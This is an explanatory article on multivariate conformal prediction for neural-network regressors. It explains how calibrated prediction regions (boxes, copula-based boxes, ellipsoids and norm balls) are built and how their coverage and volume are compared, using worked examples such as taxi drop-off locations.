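# Multivariate conformal prediction for neural-network regressors: how calibrated regions are built and how their size is measured

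## How conformal prediction calibrates a region with several outputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error guarantee on a model's predictions without changing the model. The user runs the trained model on labelled examples not used in training, records the error on each, and uses these errors to set the margin around every later prediction. The margin gives a set of values that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, often 90%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators introduced the idea in the late 1990s, and most research since then has dealt with models that predict a single number, where the set is usually an interval. When a model predicts several numbers, the set is a region in a plane or a higher-dimensional space, and there is no obvious choice of shape for it.

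A neural network might predict where a taxi passenger will get out, using the data the company has when the trip begins. Its two outputs could be the distances in kilometres east and north of the city centre. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) and *CONTRA* (2026) both use taxi drop-offs as an example. For a dispatcher who wants cars waiting nearby, an area that contains the true drop-off point for 90% of trips would be more useful than a single predicted point.

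A regressor is a model that predicts one or more real numbers from an input. Some regressors are surrogate models, which are fast learned imitations of a slow simulation. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), for instance, applies conformal prediction to surrogates that predict several quantities at once. The residual is the true output minus the predicted one. With one output, the residual is a signed number, but for the taxi it is an arrow on the map, with a length and a direction. Methods differ considerably in how they use the direction.

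### The procedure

Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2002, is the version commonly used with neural networks. It requires training the model only once, whereas full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate output. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction for any kind of output.

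1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples. Train the network on the training set only.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a single number for how badly a candidate output y fits the prediction for input x. Higher means a worse fit. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its true output.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
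4. For a new input, return every output whose score does not exceed the threshold.

For the taxi, the simplest score is the distance between the candidate point and the predicted one. Suppose the company holds back 99 trips for calibration and accepts an error rate of α = 0.1. Then (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 distances. If that distance is 1.3 km, the region for every future trip is a disc of radius 1.3 km around the predicted point, with an area of about 5.3 square kilometres.

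Ninety of the 99 calibration trips end inside their own discs. That is 90.9%, slightly more than the 90% the company wanted, and the surplus compensates for setting the threshold from a finite sample. With very few calibration examples, k can exceed the number of scores. At α = 0.1 and n = 8, for example, the formula gives k = 9, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the region is the whole plane. A finite threshold at the 90% level requires at least nine calibration examples, and with exactly nine it is the largest of their scores.

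### Why the region contains the true output

The guarantee depends on one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new example stays the same under any reordering. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one fixed distribution, because it also covers draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Exchangeability can still fail in ordinary use, for example when the company calibrates on winter trips and then predicts summer ones, or when engineers calibrate a surrogate model on one family of designs and apply it to another.

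Granted exchangeability, the proof takes a few lines. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example's true output, which nobody has observed yet. The network and the score function come from separate training data, so one fixed function produces all n+1 scores, and the scores are exchangeable because the examples are. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. Then the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n+1 scores is equally likely to be 1, 2, and so on up to n+1. The true output lies in the region exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, and that happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

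P(true output lies in the region) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the taxi example this is 90/100, or 90% on the nose. Equal scores can only raise the probability.

The same argument also gives an upper bound on coverage. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so without ties the coverage stays below 1−α+1/(n+1), which is 91% for the taxi company. The method therefore does not cover far more often than the user requested. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this bound does not limit the size of the region. A network that fits badly produces large residuals, which lead to a large threshold and large regions, even though the coverage is still close to 90%.

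The number of outputs does not affect the proof, because the score reduces each output vector to a single number and the proof depends only on how those numbers rank. Dheur and colleagues therefore state the same threshold and the same exact coverage, k/(n+1), for outputs of any dimension.

The score function must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, a condition that is easy to violate in practice. Suppose an analyst compares two networks on the calibration examples, keeps the one with the smaller error, and then calibrates on those same examples. The calibration examples have influenced the choice of network and the new example has not, so the scores are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. The risk is greater with several outputs, because an elaborate region has its own shape parameters to fit. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Variable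 Conformal Prediction* that the usual remedy is to reserve part of the calibration data for fitting the shape, which leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold.

### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over new examples. A company has only one calibration set, and if its 99 trips were unusually easy to predict, the threshold is too low and every later region is too small. The exact probability distribution of this effect's size is known if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, rather than just exchangeable, and the scores have a continuous distribution.

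Let F(t) be the probability that a new score is at most t. For a fixed calibration set the coverage is F evaluated at the threshold, that is, at the k-th smallest calibration score. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. So the coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, and the distribution of that quantity is known:

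coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n+1−k).

With n = 99 and k = 90, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation √(0.9 × 0.1/101), about 0.03. Roughly 6% of calibration sets of this size give the company a true coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration trips, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01. Users who need protection against an unlucky calibration set can choose a somewhat higher threshold, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated high probability.

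In published experiments, researchers measure coverage by counting hits on a finite test set, which adds noise of its own. *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Dheur, 2025) gives the distribution of measured coverage as a beta-binomial. With 99 calibration and 100 test examples, its standard deviation works out at about four percentage points, so a measured coverage of 86% is poor evidence that anything is wrong with the method, and a two-point difference between two methods means very little.

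### Coverage on average and coverage for a given input

The proof establishes marginal coverage, the probability that the region contains the true output when both the input and the output are random. High coverage on some inputs can therefore offset low coverage on others. Suppose 80% of trips stay in the inner city and 20% go out to the suburbs. A disc of fixed radius might contain the true point for 98% of the inner-city trips and only 58% of the suburban ones, and the average would still be 90%.

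Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to the figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% marginal coverage. The statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 and the guarantee would still hold, so long as older patients made up the difference. What a patient wants is conditional coverage, a probability of at least 1−α for the particular input at hand:

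P(true output lies in the region | input = x) ≥ 1−α for almost every x.

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution of the data. Vovk proved a version of this result, building on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof that also works for vector outputs. Suppose some method had conditional coverage of at least 1−α for every distribution. Let P be any distribution under which no single input value has positive probability, as with continuous inputs. Pick an input x and any output y, however implausible, such as a drop-off point on another continent. Now change P slightly, so that each example is (x, y) with small probability ε and otherwise comes from P.

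Under the changed distribution the output at x is always y, so the region at x must contain y with probability at least 1−α. The chance that the planted pair is among the method's n labelled examples is at most nε. As ε shrinks to zero, the two distributions therefore become impossible to tell apart from n examples, and the same bound must hold under P. Since y was arbitrary, the region at x contains each point of the output space with probability at least 1−α. Integrating this probability over an unbounded output space gives an infinite expected volume.

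A method that ignores the data, returning the whole plane with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, does just as well. By the theorem, a method that is valid for every distribution is uninformative even on smooth ones, so it cannot give small regions when the data are smooth and large ones only when they are erratic.

Weaker guarantees are possible. If the inputs fall into a few groups that each occur often, one can compute a separate threshold for each group, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Barber and colleagues examined a more ambitious compromise, coverage of at least 1−α within every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population, without naming the subgroups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at an error rate of αδ. For example, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population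 requires using 99.5% intervals for all inputs with this method. They proved that no method does essentially better than this kind of construction in expected interval length.

Lei and Wasserman constructed prediction bands for a single output that have marginal coverage at any sample size and, if the density is sufficiently regular, approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. Most later methods also have proven marginal coverage, but their conditional coverage depends on how well the network has learned the distribution of the outputs, so researchers have to check it with diagnostics.

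### The score sets the shape and the size

The only thing the proof of marginal coverage requires of the score is that it be fixed beforehand, so even a poor score gives a valid region. Suppose the taxi company ignores the network and scores each candidate point by its distance from the town hall. If the 90th smallest distance is 9 km, the region for every trip is the same disc around the town hall. It contains the promised 90% of drop-off points, but its area is 254 square kilometres, compared with 5.3 for the earlier disc. If a random number generator instead assigns a score to every square metre of the map, the region consists of scattered squares that make up roughly nine tenths of the map, and it also has the promised coverage.

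Ranking methods therefore requires a measure of region size as well as coverage. Vovk names two aims for a conformal method: validity, which is coverage at the stated level, and efficiency, which is making prediction sets as small as possible. For real-valued outputs, size is usually measured by volume, which is length for one output, area for two, ordinary volume for three, and the corresponding quantity in higher dimensions. One method is more efficient than another if its regions have smaller volume at the same coverage. Coverage must be the same because anyone can shrink a region by accepting lower coverage. Dheur insists that a comparison of sizes always include a check of coverage.

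Lei and Wasserman recall the standard result that, among all sets with a given probability content, the smallest in volume consists of the points where the probability density exceeds some cut-off. Replacing part of this set with points outside it would increase the volume, because the density outside is lower and it takes more volume to hold the same probability. This highest-density region cannot be constructed in practice because the true density is unknown, but it is the natural benchmark for other regions.

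With the network and calibration data fixed, the score determines how well a method does. According to Lützow and colleagues, the structure of the score fixes the region's geometry, and calibration adjusts only its scale. If the score is the straight-line length of the taxi's error, the region is a disc. If it is the larger of the east–west and north–south errors, the region is a square with sides twice the threshold. If the network outputs a probability density over the map and the score is minus the density, the region is all the ground above a certain density, which may be in separate pieces, such as one around the railway station and another around the airport. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important single decision in applying conformal prediction, and there are far more scores to choose from when there are several outputs.

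Methods for constructing the region fall roughly into four groups. Box methods give each output its own interval. Other methods fit a convex shape, such as an ellipsoid, to the typical pattern of the residuals. A third group trains the network to learn the full distribution of outputs, either as a density or through random samples, and builds the region from that. Transport methods learn a map between the outputs and a simple reference distribution, then use it to turn a ball in the reference space into a region of outputs. According to *TRACE* (2026) and *CONTRA*, boxes and ellipsoids include large volumes of improbable space when the true distribution is skewed or has several peaks. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* nonetheless uses an ellipsoidal score, citing its straightforward implementation and speed at prediction time.

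## Boxes: one interval for each output

The simplest region for several outputs consists of one interval for each output. With two outputs this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and with more it is a higher-dimensional box. For the taxi, the intervals for the drop-off point could be 2 to 4 km east of the centre and 1 to 2 km north of it.

Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, argue that intervals are often the most natural way to present uncertainty to practitioners. Their example is a bank that forecasts a customer's credit-line use, monthly spending and credit score together, where an error in any one of them could be costly. A loan officer can read three intervals directly but would need software to use a curved three-dimensional region, although Fan and Sesia acknowledge that curved regions can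 be smaller than boxes.

Boxes also require little from the base model, only a score for each output, so it can be ten separately trained single-output networks or one joint network. Density methods need an estimate of the outputs' conditional distribution as well as a point prediction (Rousseau and Messoudi, 2026, *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*). Boxes take little computation too. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and checking whether a point lies inside takes one comparison per side. In a two-output toy problem from Dheur and colleagues, a box method took about a hundredth of the test time of a method that samples from a learned density, although two other flexible methods were slightly faster than the box.

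### The Bonferroni correction

Calibrating each output separately at 90% does not give 90% joint coverage, the probability that all outputs lie inside their intervals at once. Suppose a network has ten outputs with independent Gaussian errors. Each 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction. The probability that all ten outputs lie inside their intervals is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

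The Bonferroni correction calibrates each of the d outputs at the stricter level 1−α/d. Each interval then misses with probability at most α/d, and the probability that at least one misses cannot exceed the sum:

P(some output misses) ≤ α/d + … + α/d = α.

A Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate α equally among the outputs, and the box then has joint coverage of at least 1 − α however the errors depend on one another. With ten outputs and α = 0.1, each interval needs 99% coverage instead of 90%. If the errors are normal, this increases each half-width from 1.645 to 2.576 standard deviations and the volume of the box by a factor of (2.576/1.645)¹⁰, or about 89.

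If the errors are independent, most of this increase is needed for joint coverage and would arise without the correction. The exact level per output is then 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%, which corresponds to a half-width of 2.559, and the Bonferroni box is only about 7% larger in volume than the box at that level. The correction becomes wasteful when outputs tend to miss together. If all ten errors were identical, the uncorrected box would have 90% joint coverage, and the 89-fold increase in volume would raise coverage to 99%, above the 90% target. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) states more generally that the bound is loose exactly when two or more misses can occur together, and that the gain from calibrating the outputs jointly grows with their dependence. The correction also requires more calibration data, since a finite threshold needs at least 99 calibration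 examples at the 99% level, compared with nine at the 90% level.

In *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested Bonferroni boxes on seven tasks in which a model predicts the next state of a simulated machine, such as a walking robot. At a 90% target, the boxes covered between 93% and 96% of test points. On the humanoid robot task, multiplying all the sides by the same factor, calibrated on separate data, reduced coverage to 90% and volume by a factor of about 5,000. A few percentage points of excess coverage can therefore make a box much larger, because a modest change in each side compounds over many outputs.

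### The maximum score and the choice of units

Joint calibration replaces the d separate thresholds with a single one. M-CP, a method that Yanfei Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, scores a candidate output vector by its worst coordinate:

s(x, y) = max(s₁(x, y₁), …, s_d(x, y_d)).

Because this score is a single number, the usual conformal threshold gives joint coverage of at least 1−α with no correction for the number of outputs.

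Dheur and colleagues combine M-CP with conformalized quantile regression, a single-output method from 2019. For each output the network predicts a lower quantile lᵢ(x) and an upper quantile uᵢ(x), for example the values that the output falls below 5% and 95% of the time. The score for that output is

sᵢ(x, yᵢ) = max(lᵢ(x) − yᵢ, yᵢ − uᵢ(x)).

It is positive when yᵢ lies outside the predicted interval and negative when it lies inside. Let q be the calibrated threshold. The largest score is at most q exactly when every score is, so the region contains y exactly when

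lᵢ(x) − q ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ(x) + q for every output i.

The intervals for the outputs together form a box, and each interval runs between two predicted quantiles. Calibration moves both ends of every interval outwards by an amount q, or inwards if q is negative. Because the quantiles depend on the input, the box can be wide for a difficult input and narrow for an easy one.

The level of the initial quantile intervals also matters. Dheur and colleagues prove that, with exact quantiles and an unlimited calibration set, M-CP achieves conditional coverage in two extreme cases if this level is chosen correctly. Each interval should have level (1−α)^(1/d) if the outputs are independent given the input, and 1−α if they are identical. In both cases the calibration correction q tends to zero.

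The maximum score gives every output's interval the same half-width q, whatever the output's unit. Suppose the taxi network predicts a trip's length in kilometres and its duration in seconds, with independent Gaussian errors whose standard deviations are 1 km and 100 s. If the score is the larger of the two absolute errors, the duration error almost always determines it. The threshold for 90% coverage is then about 164.5, so the half-widths are 164.5 km and 164.5 s. Dividing each error by its standard deviation before taking the maximum gives half-widths of 1.95 km and 195 s. This box also has 90% coverage, but about one seventieth of the area.

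Fan and Sesia report the same effect in real data on buildings' heating and cooling loads. Without scaling, the intervals are 7.2 units wide for both outputs. Standardization narrows the heating interval to 2.1 and widens the cooling interval to 9.5, reducing the box's area by more than 60%.

The user has to fix the scales before calibration, like every other part of the score. The user can estimate them from separate validation data, but the calibration set is often the only held-out data available.

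### Copulas

Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, put the outputs on a common scale by replacing each error with its rank among the calibration errors for the same output, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. A copula is the joint distribution function of such ranks. It describes how the errors depend on one another, but not their individual sizes.

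If each output has an interval at the same level u, the joint coverage is C(u, …, u), where C is the copula. The task is to find the u that makes this equal to 1−α. For independent errors C(u, …, u) = u^d, which gives the 98.95% found above for ten outputs at 90%. For errors that rise and fall in perfect step, u is simply 90%. The Gumbel copula, a family with one parameter θ ≥ 1, covers the range between these cases:

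u = (1−α)^(1/d^(1/θ)).

The formula reduces to the independent case at θ = 1 and gives a level of 96.7% for ten outputs at θ = 2. The empirical copula replaces the formula with the share of calibration examples whose ranks are all at most u, and a simple search finds the u at which this share reaches 90%.

Messoudi and colleagues tested the three versions with neural networks on eight datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. A second network predicted the size of the errors so that the size of the boxes could vary with the input. On scm20d, which has 16 outputs, the median volume at the 90% level was 5.4 million under the independence assumption, 180,000 with the Gumbel copula and 41,000 with the empirical copula. The boxes also differed in actual coverage. Averaged over all target levels, coverage on this dataset exceeded the target by about 17 percentage points under independence and fell 1.3 points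 short with the empirical copula.

The shortfall arises because the same calibration errors determine both the copula and the thresholds. It can be severe when data are scarce. In simulations by Fan and Sesia with ten outputs and a 90% target, the empirical copula covered 71% of test points with 30 calibration examples and 89% with 500. Rousseau and Messoudi, who wrote the 2021 paper with a third author, now describe the empirical copula as valid only in the limit of a large calibration set.

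CopulaCPTS, which Sophia Sun and Rose Yu developed for forecasts over several time steps, restores the coverage guarantee by splitting the calibration set. It uses one part to estimate the distribution of each output's scores and the other to calibrate the copula. A gradient search then looks for per-output thresholds that together give a small region. Sun and Yu proved marginal coverage, but Dheur and colleagues note that the method departs from the standard split procedure, so the exact coverage formulas for that procedure do not apply.

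### Standardizing without splitting the calibration set

Fan and Sesia's method, transductive standardization, avoids the split. Let eⱼ be the absolute residual for output j. The score is

max over j of (eⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ,

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute residuals for that output. If one computes both from all n+1 examples, including the new one, every example plays the same part in the calculation and the scores remain exchangeable. The difficulty is that the new residual is unknown. Fan and Sesia deal with this in four steps.

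1. For any threshold c, work out which new residuals would have a standardized score of at most c. For c ≥ 0 and below n/√(n+1), the limit for output j is μ̂ⱼ + σ̂ⱼ · c(n+1)/√(n² − (n+1)c²), where μ̂ⱼ and σ̂ⱼ come from the calibration set alone. With n = 100 and c = 3, this stretches the plain margin of 3σ̂ⱼ by about 6%.
2. Give each calibration example the highest score it could have for any value of the new residual, and take the usual threshold from these scores. The resulting box is valid but too large.
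3. Divide this box into cells, using the calibration residuals as grid lines. Within one cell the new residual can vary only a little, so the worst case is milder. Compute a threshold for each cell and keep only the part of the cell that satisfies it.
4. Draw a single box around everything that remains.

With 100 calibration examples and ten outputs, there are about 10²⁰ cells. Fan and Sesia prove that searching at most n+1 of them per output is enough, which takes between d²n log n and d²n² operations in total. The half-widths do not depend on the new input, so the user computes them only once and, with plain absolute residuals, every input gets a box of the same size.

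The final box has joint coverage of at least 1−α at any sample size. This guarantee assumes exchangeability and continuously distributed residuals with finite variance. In simulations with infinite variance, coverage stayed close to the target, though the boxes grew.

The table gives average volumes from a simulation with ten outputs, independent Gaussian noise and standard deviations from 1 to 10. CHR, a 2024 method by Max Sampson and Kung-Sik Chan, estimates the scales on one part of the calibration set and the threshold on the other. Each volume is a product of half-widths. Mean coverage was between 90% and 93%.

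| Calibration examples | Unscaled maximum | CHR | Transductive standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁰ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 500 | 8.5 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Most of the gain comes from scaling, and avoiding the split helps mainly when calibration data are scarce. When Fan and Sesia gave all ten outputs the same noise level, the unscaled maximum produced the smallest valid boxes. Their volume was less than half that of the standardized boxes at 30 examples and about 5% smaller at 500.

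On four of six real datasets, transductive standardization gave the smallest volume among the methods with a guarantee. On a river-flow dataset, its average volume was about eight times that of CHR, probably because a few outliers inflated the standard deviations. The base models were random forests and a linear regression, so these tests provide no direct evidence about neural networks. However, the calibration step uses only the residuals and works the same way for any model.

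Rousseau and Messoudi reduce the sensitivity to outliers by measuring scale with a quantile, such as the 90th percentile of each output's absolute residuals. One additional residual can move a quantile only as far as a neighbouring calibration value, which gives a lower bound Lⱼ and an upper bound Uⱼ on the scale. Dividing the calibration residuals by Lⱼ gives the largest possible threshold λ, so the box with half-widths λUⱼ is valid. Their best-ranked region for volume was tighter, but it is a union of up to 2^d boxes with a stepped boundary and no longer provides one interval per output. With 16 outputs, the union could contain 65,536 boxes, though many are redundant.

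### Learning the proportions of the box

Equalizing the scales does not necessarily minimize volume. If only one of two outputs has occasional very large errors, letting its interval miss more often and slightly widening the other may give a smaller box with the same coverage. Bai and colleagues therefore choose the half-widths by minimizing the box's volume, subject to covering at least 90% of a calibration set. The number of covered points changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They replace it with a smooth penalty so that they can use ordinary gradient methods.

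The optimized box fits its own calibration set too closely to have an exact coverage guarantee. To restore the guarantee, Bai and colleagues keep the box's proportions and use a second calibration set to rescale all its sides by one common factor. The learned boxes were smaller than rescaled Bonferroni boxes on all seven simulated-machine tasks. They were smaller by 18% on one task and by a factor of 15 on another, but by a factor of about two or less on most. In the paper's single-output experiments, a similar optimization shortened the intervals but worsened conditional coverage.

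### The empty corners

The main objection to boxes is that they fit correlated errors poorly. When two errors are strongly correlated, the likely outputs lie along a diagonal, and a box that contains them must also contain two nearly empty corners. Joint calibration can change the box's side lengths but cannot tilt it. A copula fitted to absolute residuals has the same limitation. For centred Gaussian errors, it is identical for correlations of 0.9 and −0.9, even though the likely outputs lie along opposite diagonals.

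Like correlation, a curved relationship between outputs can leave empty space in a box. Dheur and colleagues simulated two outputs whose likely values form an arc. At 80% coverage, the M-CP box had a median area of 8.47, compared with 6.80 for a region built from the learned density. A union of balls around random samples had an area of 9.16, larger than the box despite its more flexible shape.

The corners matter most to a user who combines the outputs. If two errors have unit variance and a correlation of −0.9, their sum stays within 0.74 of zero 90% of the time, but even an uncorrected box, with half-widths of 1.645, includes sums as far from zero as 3.29. Fan and Sesia's simulations do not test for this loss of precision, because their noise is independent across outputs.

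Proponents of boxes argue that many users want intervals, and that methods for irregular regions solve a different problem. An engineer who sizes a building's boiler and chiller separately needs a limit for each load. Getting these limits from a region of another shape means drawing a box around it, and that box can be larger than one built directly. For two independent Gaussian errors with unit variance, the 90% disc has an area of 14.5 and the 90% square has an area of 15.2, but the square that encloses the disc has an area of 18.4.

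## Ellipsoids, norm balls and zonotopes fitted to the errors

One way to avoid a box's empty corners is to choose a family of simple shapes that can tilt, such as ellipses, and fit one to past residuals. The region can still be described briefly: an ellipsoid for 16 outputs needs only a centre and a symmetric matrix with 136 distinct entries, and checking whether a point lies inside takes one short calculation. Several of these families also have a formula for their volume, so an optimizer can search directly for a small region. The main risk is that the likely outputs do not have the chosen shape.

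### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance measures an error relative to the usual spread of errors in the same direction. Let e = y − f(x) be the difference between a candidate output y and the network's prediction f(x). Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the residuals, with each output's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between outputs elsewhere. The score is

s(x, y) = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e).

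If the taxi network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 km along a main road and 0.5 km across it, a 2 km error along the road gets the same score as a 0.5 km error across it. Outputs in different units need no separate scaling, because Σ already contains their scales.

The region is an ellipsoid centred on the prediction. With d outputs and a calibrated threshold q, its volume is

V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · q^d · √(det Σ).

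The first factor is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π for two outputs and 4π/3 for three. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For fixed variances, the determinant det Σ falls towards zero as the errors become more strongly correlated, and the ellipsoid becomes thinner.

If two outputs have Gaussian errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, then det Σ = 1 − ρ². The squared score has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 90% of its values lie below 4.61. With unlimited calibration data, the area of the ellipse is therefore π × 4.61 × √(1 − ρ²). The Bonferroni box has a half-width of 1.96 for each output, whatever the correlation.

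| Correlation | Ellipse | Bonferroni box | Jointly calibrated square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 15.4 | 12.9 |

For Gaussian errors, the ellipse is the highest-density region and therefore the smallest region with 90% coverage. At a correlation of 0.9, its area is less than half that of even the jointly calibrated square.

In 2021, Johnstone and Cox proposed conformal ellipsoids based on a single covariance matrix. The user has to estimate this matrix without the calibration set, typically from the training residuals. If the network has overfitted, those residuals can be a poor guide to the errors on new data. Calibration then corrects the size of the ellipsoid but not its proportions.

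On real data, the ability to tilt does not always make an ellipsoid smaller than a box. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, compared these ellipsoids with quantile-regression boxes on nine datasets. The ellipsoid had the smaller average volume on six datasets at 90% coverage but on only three at 99%. The boxes could widen and narrow with the input, whereas the ellipsoid had the same size and shape for every input.

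### A covariance matrix for each input

An ellipsoid can also vary with the input if the covariance matrix does. Messoudi and colleagues (2022) estimate the matrix from the training examples nearest to the new input, which requires searching the training data for every prediction. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, train a network to predict the matrix instead. Their method extends a common technique for single outputs, dividing each residual by a predicted standard deviation.

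A covariance matrix must be symmetric and assign positive variance to every direction. To ensure this, the network outputs a lower-triangular matrix L(x) with positive diagonal entries, and the covariance is Σ(x) = L(x)L(x)ᵀ. Training minimizes the average of

½ log det Σ(x) + ½ eᵀ Σ(x)⁻¹ e,

which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian model without its constant. The first term penalizes a large covariance, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted covariance. With many outputs, the network can predict a separate variance for each output plus a few shared factors, so that the number of entries grows in proportion to d and not to d². The point predictor can stay fixed throughout, so the method also works for an existing network.

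The Gaussian model serves only to fit the ellipsoids, and marginal coverage does not depend on it. Braun and colleagues also prove that the regions approach conditional coverage as the data grow, if the network learns the true mean and covariance and the outputs have the form

y = f(x) + T(x)w,

where the noise w has the same distribution for every input. The proof also needs some regularity conditions, such as bounded outputs. Under this assumption the input can stretch and rotate the error distribution, but it cannot change a single peak into two.

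On all eight real datasets at 90% coverage, the predicted covariance gave a smaller average volume than a single covariance matrix. For taxi drop-offs, the root volume (the d-th root of the volume, where d is the number of outputs) fell only slightly, from 3.45 to 3.33. On rf1, a river-flow dataset with eight outputs, it fell from 0.60 to 0.28, which corresponds to a volume several hundred times smaller.

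### Sums and other projections of the outputs

Ellipsoids are also convenient when a user cares about combinations of the outputs. Braun and colleagues give the example of an investor whose return depends on a weighted sum of gas and electricity prices. If a matrix M turns the outputs into the quantities of interest, those quantities have predicted mean Mf(x) and predicted covariance MΣ(x)Mᵀ. The user computes the Mahalanobis score from these and calibrates a new threshold, without retraining the network.

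Calibrating the combination directly gives a tighter region than projecting the original ellipsoid. In the earlier example of two errors with unit variance and a correlation of −0.9, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.447. Direct calibration recovers its 90% interval of ±0.74. Projecting the 90% ellipse gives ±2.15 × 0.447, or ±0.96, which is still far narrower than the interval from a box. The projected interval is too wide because many points outside the ellipse have sums inside that interval.

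The projected intervals do have one advantage over an interval calibrated for a single sum, whose guarantee covers only that sum. Whenever the true output lies in the ellipse, the intervals for all possible combinations are correct at once, so they hold jointly with 90% probability.

In tests with random projections of the same eight datasets, the predicted covariance gave smaller regions for every dataset than a single covariance matrix did, even though both methods calibrated the projected outputs directly.

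The Gaussian model can also update a region when one output becomes known. If a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, the covariance between glucose and cholesterol gives a new mean and a smaller variance for cholesterol. With Gaussian errors of unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the 90% interval narrows from ±1.64 to ±0.72. The score for the unknown output needs its own calibration, and the coverage guarantee then holds on average over the values of the known outputs.

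Calibration relies more on the model when records are incomplete. Braun and colleagues convert the distance for the observed outputs into a probability under the Gaussian model, so that records with different numbers of observed outputs can be compared. The guarantee covers only new examples with the same pattern of missing values. When they removed outputs at random, coverage of the full output vector dropped to about 81% on two datasets with 16 outputs, against a target of 90%.

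### Minimizing the volume directly

A covariance matrix describes the spread of the errors, but for non-Gaussian errors it need not give the smallest ellipsoid with 90% coverage, and an ellipsoid may not be the best shape. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues therefore fit the region by minimizing its volume, and they allow the ball of any norm, not just the Euclidean one. A norm measures a vector's length, and its ball contains all vectors up to a certain length.

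For most of their experiments they use the p-norms,

‖z‖ₚ = (|z₁|^p + … + |z_d|^p)^(1/p).

In two dimensions the ball is a diamond at p = 1 and a disc at p = 2, and it approaches a square as p grows. Below p = 1 the formula is not strictly a norm, and the ball becomes a star with inward-curving sides. A matrix Λ stretches and tilts the ball, so the disc becomes an ellipse and the square becomes a parallelogram.

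For a given p, Λ and predictor f, the ball has to be just large enough to contain the required share of the training examples. Let σ be the smallest value such that ‖Λ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))‖ₚ ≤ σ for that share. With 100 examples and a 90% target, σ is the 90th smallest of these lengths. The loss is the logarithm of the resulting volume:

log Vₚ − log det Λ + d log σ,

where Vₚ = 2^d Γ(1 + 1/p)^d / Γ(1 + d/p) is the volume of the p-norm ball of radius 1. Multiplying Λ by a constant changes the last two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so only the proportions of Λ matter.

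Finding the exact minimum for a fixed norm and predictor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Braun and colleagues give a convex approximation and an iterative method that can stop at a local minimum. They use ordinary gradient descent to learn p as well. In simulations, the learned p was 1.98 for Gaussian data, close to the p = 2 of an ellipse, and 0.56 for points spread evenly over a three-dimensional star with p = 0.5.

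The loss can train the predictor as well as the shape. Only the example that determines σ contributes to the gradient of the last term, so each update moves the prediction closer to that example. Errors far outside the region have no direct influence, so the method resists outliers as long as their fraction is below the permitted error rate. The prediction becomes the centre of a small region and may no longer be the best estimate of the mean. A user who needs the mean can keep the predictor fixed and fit a separate offset for the centre.

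To let the region vary with the input, a second network predicts Λ(x), and the loss uses the volume averaged over the training inputs. Training has three stages:

1. Train the predictor on squared error.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and train the shape network on its residuals.
3. Train both networks together on the volume loss.

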